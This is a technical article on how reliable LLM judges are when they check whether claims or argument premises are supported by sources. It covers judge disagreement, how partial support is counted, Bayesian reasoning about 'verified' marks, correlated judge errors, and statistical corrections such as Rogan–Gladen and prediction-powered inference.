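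The strict figures measure only the support in the quotations, and the guidelines often contain more. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek V4 Flash look for the missing details in the sections that each model had read. Adding the passages it found raised the supported share of all Claude Opus 5's claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. The second figure is less reliable because a program checked only that the added passages were genuine, and nobody checked whether they filled the gaps.

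### Three judges on the same videos

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026) examined answers in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cited YouTube videos. They collected 11,943 claims, each citing one video, from answers to medical, economic and general questions. Three judges received the same prompt and evidence: the video's transcript, title, description and upload date.

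Across the three subject areas, Gemini 3 Flash called 3.8% to 6.0% of claims unsupported and Grok 4.1 Fast called 3.7% to 6.5% unsupported. GPT-5.2's range was 12.2% to 18.7%. Most of the difference comes from one label, "overstated", for claims that have a basis in the video but exaggerate its certainty or scope. These are the figures for general questions:

| Judge | Unsupported | Of which overstated | Unsupported for other reasons |
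|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.0% | 0.4% | 5.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.5% | 0.7% | 5.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.7% | 11.3% | 7.4% |

Excluding overstated claims, which are a kind of partially supported claim, shrinks a threefold gap between the judges to less than two points. The judges therefore differ mainly in how much exaggeration they accept. The separation of overstated claims from the rest is approximate because the judges also apply the labels differently. For example, one video said that a nail condition becomes less frequent from the thumb to the other fingers, but the claim was that it becomes less severe. Gemini 3 Flash labeled the claim overstated, GPT-5.2 labeled it unverifiable, and Grok 4.1 Fast accepted it.

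These judges could disagree about premise 3 in the same way, because they are prompted to accept logical consequences of statements in a video but to reject a hypothesis presented as a proven fact.

Two annotators checked separate samples of 102 and 101 claims, each balanced between claims that Gemini 3 Flash had passed and claims it had flagged. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the annotators on 90.2% of claims in the first sample and 95.0% in the second, GPT-5.2 on 82.4% and 94.1%, and Grok 4.1 Fast on 80.4% and 90.1%. In the second sample, Gemini 3 Flash had flagged all 46 claims that the annotator found unsupported.

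That result is weaker than it looks, for the same reason as in LLMpedia. Gemini 3 Flash passed about 95% of the claims, but the second sample included only 50 of those it passed. Finding no errors in 50 claims is compatible with an error rate of up to about 6%, and errors at that rate would double its published figure.

The check also cannot show which judge's rate is right. The claims that only GPT-5.2 flagged matter most, and samples balanced on Gemini's verdicts probably contain few of them. The first annotator accepted 12 claims that GPT-5.2 had flagged, which suggests that GPT-5.2 was stricter than that annotator. A random sample of the claims on which the judges disagreed would be a better test.

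The support rate also depends on the evidence the judge is given. In a separate sample, half of the claims had been judged unsupported from text alone. When Gemini 3 Flash was also given the videos, it accepted 62.6% of the sample. Some claims had apparently described things that were shown on screen but not said aloud.

### Judges that outsiders can't inspect

Anyone with access to the models could rerun the three audits above. In Webb (2026), *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, the AI company Oumi examined AI Overviews, the summaries Google places above its search results. Outsiders couldn't rerun this audit because the judge, HallOumi++, was Oumi's own unreleased model.

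HallOumi++ classified 67% of 4,876 claims as supported by the passages Google cited. Of the 1,609 overviews, 39% were correct and had support for every claim. A Miami Herald story reported that more than half of the accurate overviews were "ungrounded" (842 of 1,472, or 57%). These figures are compatible because an overview contains about three claims on average, and one unsupported claim is enough to make it ungrounded.

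The human check of the judge was limited. Webb gives the example of 25 accurate overviews, on which the judge made no false positive errors and about 3% false negative errors, but doesn't say which kind of mistake each term refers to. Webb also doesn't explain whether HallOumi++ labels such as "inferred" and "common knowledge" count as supported. The judge was given only the fragments of web pages that Google linked to, so it may have rejected claims supported elsewhere on those pages.

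Commercial products can disclose even less. Google sells a service that scores how well a text is "grounded" in documents the customer supplies. Its documentation, Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*, states that a claim counts as ungrounded if the documents only partly entail it. In one example, the documents list Kate Winslet and Leonardo DiCaprio as the stars of *Titanic*, but the text lists Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The service gives the sentence no citation, even though the documents support the part about Winslet.

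The documentation also explains that each sentence counts as one claim. If the resident put premises 3 and 4 into one sentence, a missing figure for travel time would leave both without a citation. Customers can change the citation threshold from its default of 0.6. The service answers in under half a second.

Google Cloud does not name the model behind the score, give an error rate, or compare the scores with human labels. The overall score only "loosely approximates" the share of grounded claims. Customers therefore know what standard the service is meant to apply but not how often it applies that standard correctly.

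### How far the choices move a figure

Suppose a judge finds premises 1, 2 and 4 of the resident's argument fully supported and premise 3 partially supported, and abstains on premise 5. The argument is then 60% supported under strict counting, 80% under lenient counting, and 70% if partial support counts half, as in the TREC scores.

A published support rate can depend heavily on whether it counts partial support. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of open biomedical questions, a judge read the title and abstract of each paper that a model cited. The judge found that 41.2% of DeepSeek V4's 3,342 citations supported the claim and another 45.8% partly supported it. The support rate for the same citations could therefore be reported as 41% or 87%.

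The name of a rate doesn't always show whether it includes partial support. The prompt in *InsightRAG* (2026), a study of automatically written literature surveys, tells the judge to be a strict evaluator and to separate full from partial support, but the published "Supported" rate combines the two. *GANDR* (2026), which checks legal answers, groups partial support with the claims that need attention. Two annotators with legal training labelled 148 of its claims without seeing the tool's verdicts. About 80% of the tool's flags were correct by their labels, and the tool caught 87.5% of the claims they questioned. The sample was stratified, so the share of correct flags could be different in ordinary use.

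Changing the judge usually has a smaller effect than changing how partial support counts. Zhang and colleagues had two more models judge the same clinical claims. The table gives the share that each judge called fully supported:

| Model that wrote the claims | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5 mini | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 79.0% | 77.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73.5% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
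| Claude Opus 5 | 37.8% | 38.9% | 29.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.8% | 31.1% | 24.0% |

For these four models, the choice of judge changes the strict support rate by 9 to 20 points. Counting partial support under the first judge adds 21 points (GPT-5 mini) to 66 points (Kimi K3). The top five models are the same, and in the same order, under all three judges, so the ranking is much more stable than the rates. Grok 4.3's rates are probably too low by the annotators' standard, since the annotators found DeepSeek V4 Flash a little too strict.

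No single correction to published support rates would work for every audit. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), fifteen researchers checked 80 claims from long AI-written answers and agreed with an LLM judge 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge marked the claim as fully supported and the researcher did not, so the judge's rate of full support was about 22 points higher than the researchers' rate. Part of the disagreement came from one system whose claims were hard to interpret, and excluding it raised agreement to 75%.

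In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained one model with five methods meant to make its answers more factual. The choice of judge and the choice of evidence source each changed the scores more than any of the methods did. The scores also counted supported claims that had nothing to do with the question. Removing these lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 points for the methods that produced long answers. A premise check that reports only a percentage has the same weakness, because adding true premises that the conclusion doesn't need can raise an argument's score.

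## What a judge's error rates imply for a "verified" premise

Benchmarks measure how often a judge accepts claims that people have already labelled supported or unsupported. A reader who sees "verified" wants to know how likely it is that the premise is supported. Calculating that with Bayes' rule requires both the judge's error rates and the share of premises that were supported to begin with.

Suppose that share is 70%, and that the judge accepts 85% of supported premises and rejects 75% of unsupported ones. These rates are invented, but they give a balanced accuracy of 80%, about level with the best averages on LLM-AggreFact. For 1,000 premises, the counts are:

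| | Supported | Not supported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked "verified" | 595 | 75 | 670 |
| Not marked | 105 | 225 | 330 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The check marks 67% of the premises, and 89% of the marked ones are supported. With $\pi$ for the share supported at the start, $s$ for the share of supported premises that the judge accepts and $t$ for the share of unsupported premises that it rejects,

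$$P(\text{supported} \mid \text{verified}) = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t)} = \frac{0.595}{0.670} \approx 0.89.$$

A missing mark is less informative than a mark. Of the 330 unmarked premises, 105 (32%) are supported, so a resident who dropped every unmarked premise would often drop a good one.

### Five marks at once

The resident's argument needs all five premises. If the judge marks all five as verified and its errors on them are independent, the chance that all five are supported rises from $0.7^5$, or 17%, before the check to $0.888^5$, or 55%, after it. That leaves a 45% chance that at least one premise lacks support.

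Errors in one argument are probably not independent. If premises 1 and 3 both rest on the same town report, a judge that misreads the report could get both wrong. Suppose each premise still has an 11.2% chance of being unsupported, given that all five are marked "verified". In the worst case, no argument has more than one error, so the five chances add up to 56%, which leaves a 44% chance that all five premises are supported. In the best case, the errors always occur together, and that chance is 89%. Without assuming independence, it can be anywhere from 44% to 89%. Errors that cluster push it towards 89%, though an argument with one false mark is then likely to have several.

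Premise 5 is a value judgement, so a mark on it would suggest a problem with the judge. For the four factual premises alone, the chance is 62% if errors are independent and between 55% and 89% without that assumption.

Assuming independent errors, each "verified" mark would have to be right 99% of the time for the resident to be 95% sure of all five premises. A judge that still accepted 85% of supported premises would have to lower its false-support rate from 25% to about 2%. The decision model Jev came close to that rate when only its most confident verdicts were counted, but those verdicts covered only about a third of the claims.

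### When fewer premises are supported

People have most reason to check an argument they doubt, and a mark is less reliable there. The table keeps the judge's two rates fixed and changes only the share of premises that were supported at the start:

| Supported at the start | Marked "verified" | Supported, if marked | Supported, if not marked | All five supported, if all marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
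| 90% | 79% | 97% | 64% | 85% |
| 70% | 67% | 89% | 32% | 55% |
| 50% | 55% | 77% | 17% | 28% |
| 30% | 43% | 59% | 8% | 7% |

The last column assumes independent errors. In every row, a "verified" mark multiplies the odds that a premise is supported by $s/(1-t) = 0.85/0.25 = 3.4$. That turns odds of 7 to 3 into about 8 to 1, but odds of 3 to 7 into only about 3 to 2.

*Transportability of Prognostic Markers* (2025), a paper on medical prediction, calls this kind of calculation "transportation by accuracy" because it carries the two accuracy rates unchanged into a population with a different share of cases. Assuming constant rates is a strong assumption for a premise check, because a batch with more unsupported premises may also contain harder ones. For instance, when the packet contained related evidence, the Ostrava group's system did much worse on claims it should have left open.

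### More passages, more false marks

Some programs test a premise against each retrieved passage separately and mark it "verified" if the judge accepts any one of them. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts an unsupported premise on 5% of passages. With eight passages and independent errors, the chance of at least one wrong acceptance is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 34\%.$$

If the judge accepts 85% of supported premises and 70% of the premises it checks are supported, a "verified" mark based on one passage is right 98% of the time, and a mark based on the best of eight passages is right 85% of the time. The chance that five marked premises are all supported falls from 88% to 46%. Retrieving more passages also makes the packet more likely to contain real evidence, so the judge should accept more of the supported premises. But even if it accepted all of them, the chance that all five marked premises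 are supported would rise only to 51%.

Errors across the eight passages won't be fully independent. A judge that accepts premise 3 because it learned in training about other towns where lower limits saved lives may make that mistake with every passage or with none, and the false-support rate then stays near 5%. If the errors never coincide, the rate is 40%. The calculation should also use the rate for single passages, which can be lower than the rate for whole documents, as it was when Godbole and Jia split up the WiCE documents.

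A developer could require two accepted passages instead of one. If the judge's errors are independent, that would bring false support back to about 6%. It would also reject any premise for which only one good passage exists. Premise 3 may well be one, since few sources besides the town's own report are likely to count deaths on its roads. Alternatively, the developer could set a stricter threshold, but to hold false support at 5% over eight passages, the judge could wrongly accept only about 0.6% of passages.

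### A second judge with the same blind spots

If two judges each accept 25% of unsupported premises, as assumed here, and their errors are independent, requiring both to accept a premise lets through about 6% of the unsupported ones ($0.25^2$). Real judges often fail on the same items, so the actual share is probably higher.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine LLMs from seven model families label 1,000 NLI items, each of which 100 people had already labelled. The average correlation between two models' errors, $\bar\rho$, was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry the same information:

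$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\bar\rho} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2.$$

All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The majority vote was right on 72.0% of all items, and the best single model was right on 71.8%. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

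Kohli counts the most common human label as correct, and a third of the items came from the group that people disagreed on most. Some of the models' shared errors may therefore be readings that many people would defend. Such readings can't explain all the shared errors, because on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent ones.

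More accurate models also tend to make the same errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked judges which of two responses was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors overlap more among accurate models and among models from the same developer.

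For two judges with the assumed rates and an error correlation of $\rho$, the share of unsupported premises that both accept is $0.25^2 + \rho \times 0.25 \times 0.75$. The table applies the measured correlations to the resident's argument. These correlations were measured on other tasks, with all items pooled, so the results are only illustrative.

| Judges that must accept | Unsupported premises accepted | Supported, if marked | All five supported, if all marked |
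|---|---|---|---|
| One | 25% | 89% | 55% |
| Two, independent errors | 6% | 96% | 83% |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 14% | 93% | 70% |
| Two, correlation 0.56 | 17% | 92% | 65% |

The second judge still helps, but with a correlation of 0.56 the gain is about a third of what independent judges would give. Choosing a different type of judge may not increase the gain much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that decision models and LLMs tend to make the same mistakes when grading against a rubric. Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by adding five small open models to six leading ones, which raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three leading models above still did better on their own, at 93.3%.

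A majority vote can do worse than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option.

### Recovering the true rate from the marks

Someone who publishes a support rate faces an easier task than the resident, because errors over many premises follow a predictable pattern. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen described the correction in 1978, for tests that screen people for a disease. The share of premises that the judge marks, $p$, consists of correct and false marks:

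$$p = \pi s + (1-\pi)(1-t).$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate. With the observed 67% and the judge's two rates, it recovers the original 70%:

$$\hat\pi = \frac{p + t - 1}{s + t - 1} = \frac{0.67 + 0.75 - 1}{0.85 + 0.75 - 1} = \frac{0.42}{0.60} = 0.70.$$

The raw rate was off by only three points here because the unsupported premises the judge marked as supported nearly cancelled out the supported ones it missed. If 30% of the premises were supported, the judge would mark 43% as supported, and the correction would matter much more.

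In practice nobody knows $s$ and $t$ exactly. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) estimates them from a human-labelled sample and derives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from that sample. With 1,000 judged premises and 200 labelled ones, the 95% interval extends about ten points on each side of the 70%. Judging a million more premises would barely narrow it, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 200 labels.

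### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a newer method, uses the labels more directly. People label a random sample of the premises, and the judge's average error on that sample is used to correct its rate on the rest. Suppose the judge marks 134 of 200 sampled premises as supported and people mark 140. The judge's rate on the sample is three points too low, so PPI adds three points to the judge's 67% to get 70%.

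A refinement called PPI++ starts from the people's rate on the sample and adjusts it by a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets:

$$\hat\pi = \bar{Y}_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\,(p_{\text{rest}} - p_{\text{sample}}).$$

The better the judge, the larger the best value of $\lambda$. In this example it is about 0.47.

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen for large samples when the labelled and unlabelled items come from the same population. The middle column of the table applies the paper's variance formulas to 1,000 judged premises and 200 labelled ones. The last column shows the effect of reusing the old labels for a new batch in which only 40% of the premises are supported and the judge therefore marks 49% as supported.

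| Method | Same population, with 95% margin | New batch, true share 40% |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 human labels alone | 70% ± 6.4 points | 70% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 70% ± 10.1 points | 40% |
| PPI | 70% ± 6.5 points | 52% |
| PPI++ | 70% ± 5.4 points | 61% |

With a judge of this quality, plain PPI is no more precise than the 200 labels alone, and Rogan–Gladen is clearly less precise. Lee and colleagues also found that none of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was accurate enough for the corrected rate to beat human labels alone. By their formula, a judge that is equally good on supported and unsupported claims must be right on at least 85% of them to do so, even in the most favourable case, where half the claims are supported. No judge averages 85% on LLM-AggreFact.

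The last column shows Rogan–Gladen's advantage. It needs only the judge's two error rates to stay the same, whereas PPI needs the average difference between labels and verdicts to stay the same, which changes with the share of supported premises. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) also confirmed it, although it proposes a rival method. Rogan–Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7 points as the mix changed, while the rival method's reached 14. A fresh random sample of labels from the new batch would remove the problem for PPI but would require more labelling.

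### Error rates that don't carry over

The same judge can have different error rates on different sets of premises. Suppose it accepts 95% of supported premises when one sentence states them outright, but 55% when it has to calculate or combine passages. If three quarters of the supported premises in the labelled sample are stated outright, it accepts 85% of them overall. In a new domain where only half are stated outright, it accepts 75%. If 70% of the premises in that domain are supported, the judge would mark 60% of all premises as verified. The correction, still using the old 85%, would change this to 58%, which is further from the true 70%.

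*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) states the general result. The error in the carried-over rate equals the covariance, across kinds of item, between how much more common a kind has become and how accurate the judge is on it. The carried-over rate can therefore be wrong only if the mix of items changes and the judge's accuracy varies across kinds. Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the rates separately for each kind of item, which would work for premise types such as "causal" or "numerical" if each type had enough labels.

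The correction also fails when the judge is near chance. Its denominator, $s+t-1$, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts supported and unsupported premises equally often. When the denominator is 0.1, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate becomes an error of ten points in the corrected rate.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that correcting two models' grades with the same error rates can make a comparison less accurate. Two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from the exam benchmark MMLU-Pro, and an LLM judge graded the answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the uncorrected grades put it 13 points behind. The judge could barely tell right answers from wrong ones for Gemma (a Rogan–Gladen denominator of 0.09) and was mediocre at it for Qwen (0.38). The Rogan–Gladen correction with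 one set of error rates for both models put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 ahead.

PPI++ did better because it gives a poor judge little weight and relies more on the human labels. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but its estimate was 15 points, and its interval of 6 to 24 points excluded the true value.

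When a judge misses most failures, a low number of flags is almost no evidence that failures are rare. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an LLM judge that monitors automated customer transactions and catches roughly 20% of failures. If such a judge flags 10% of cases, the true rate could be 50%, assuming no false alarms. If it flags none, no correction can recover the true rate. The paper describes its own figures as rough, partly because the 20% refers to types of failure, while the flags refer to single turns in a conversation. Premise checks can have a similar problem, because error rates measured on single sentences may not apply to premises that a program has split or merged.

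Correcting for a judge's errors may settle little, as one applied case shows. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) compared an outcome's rate under two conditions of an interactive test. The automatic scorer's labels gave a difference of 11.3 percentage points. Applying Rogan–Gladen to each condition separately reduced it to 3.2 points, with an interval that includes zero. Labels from an LLM rater on all 300 items gave 7.0 points. The paper describes the corrected figure as near the rater's, but it is 3.8 points below it, while the raw figure was 4.3 points above. PPI could not improve the rater's estimate because the rater had already labelled every item, and using a correction from a separate audit would have required the untested assumption that the scorer makes the same errors in both settings.

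### A corrected rate and a single premise

Rogan–Gladen and PPI estimate the share of supported premises among many, but they don't identify which of the 670 marked premises are the 75 without support. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives impossible values when applied to a single premise. For a marked premise, the observed rate is 100%, so the formula gives $0.75/0.60$, or 125%. For an unmarked premise, it gives −42%.

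Bayes' rule gives 89% for a single premise, but that figure describes a group: among many marked premises like these, 89% would be supported. Premise 3 makes a causal claim, and marked causal premises might be supported much less often. If only 40% of causal premises were supported and the judge wrongly accepted 60% of the others, because it took "fell after" as evidence for "reduced", a mark would be right 49% of the time. This narrower group is more relevant to premise 3, but hardly any error rates for causal premises have been published, and a resident with five premises can't measure them. The resident would learn more about whether premise 3 is supported by reading the two sentences from the town's report than by using any of these formulas.

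### Carrying doubt through a chain of reasoning

An argument can also have intermediate conclusions that depend on earlier steps. Taking the lowest score, as PremiseCheck does, ignores how doubts add up, and multiplying the scores assumes that the argument needs every premise. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, ARES, that handles both problems.

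ARES starts with a probability for each basic premise. In each run, the program includes each premise with its assigned probability. An entailment model then estimates how likely the included premises are to entail the next step, and the program keeps the step with that estimated probability. Later steps can rely only on the premises and steps the program has kept. A step's score is the average of the model's estimates over many runs.

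Each marked premise in the resident's argument could be given a probability of 0.89. If the entailment model returns 1 when all five premises are present and 0 otherwise, the conclusion scores 0.55, the same as multiplying the five probabilities. But the case for a lower limit might still hold without premise 1, that most of the serious crashes happen on residential streets. If the model returned 0.6 when only that premise was missing, the score would rise to 0.59.

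ARES worked very well on synthetic logic puzzles in which one step used a rule that didn't exist. The next step followed correctly from the bad one, so other methods often accepted it, while ARES rejected it. With GPT-4o mini as the entailment model, ARES scored 90% on F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms, while an LLM judge that read the whole chain scored 63%. On PRMBench, a benchmark of less artificial reasoning chains, both scored 64%.

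ARES comes with a guarantee. For a chain of $m$ derived steps, the program needs

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

runs to bring every score within $\varepsilon$ of its exact value with a probability of at least $1-\delta$. Ten steps, a margin of 0.1 and a probability of 90% take 265 runs. The "exact value" is the score that infinitely many runs would produce with the same entailment model, so the guarantee covers sampling error and nothing else. It holds for any entailment model, however poor. If the model gives 0.9 to the step from "deaths fell after the limit" to "the limit reduced deaths", more runs only bring the score closer to a figure that contains this mistake.

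You et al. acknowledge that poor calibration of the entailment model makes the scores unreliable. They also take the premises' probabilities as given and sample the premises independently. In their puzzle tests, setting those probabilities to 1 worked best with a probabilistic entailment model, which makes sense for rules that are part of the puzzle. It is therefore still unknown how well ARES works with uncertain premises from a retrieval-based check. The 0.89 would have to come from a judge's measured error rates, which are hard to carry over to a new argument.

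### Whose label counts as correct

These formulas all compare the judge with a reference label. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the label or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. They write that the target may have to be a distribution of human judgements when annotators differ systematically.

The choice of standard can change the results a great deal. Suppose the first table used lenient labels, and that 100 of the 700 supported premises are cases like premise 3, which strict annotators would call unsupported. The judge marked 60 of those 100. Its verdicts are the same in both columns below:

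| | Lenient labels | Strict labels |
|---|---|---|
| Supported premises, of 1,000 | 700 | 600 |
| Supported premises that the judge accepts | 85% | 89% |
| Unsupported premises that the judge rejects | 75% | 66% |
| Supported, if marked | 89% | 80% |
| All five supported, if all marked | 55% | 32% |

The Rogan–Gladen estimate is 70% with the lenient error rates and 60% with the strict ones, and each is correct for its own standard. Their average would describe neither group of annotators. Errors come from mixing the standards, for instance when someone uses a judge's error rates from a benchmark with lenient labels to tell a strict reader how far to trust a mark.

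A judge's measured error rates also depend on how annotators label the data. In the TREC study by Thakur and colleagues, GPT-4o agreed more with labels that assessors made by editing its answers than with labels they made independently. Error rates measured against edited labels would make a judge look better, and probabilities calculated from them would overstate how often a reader who hadn't seen the judge's answer would agree with it.
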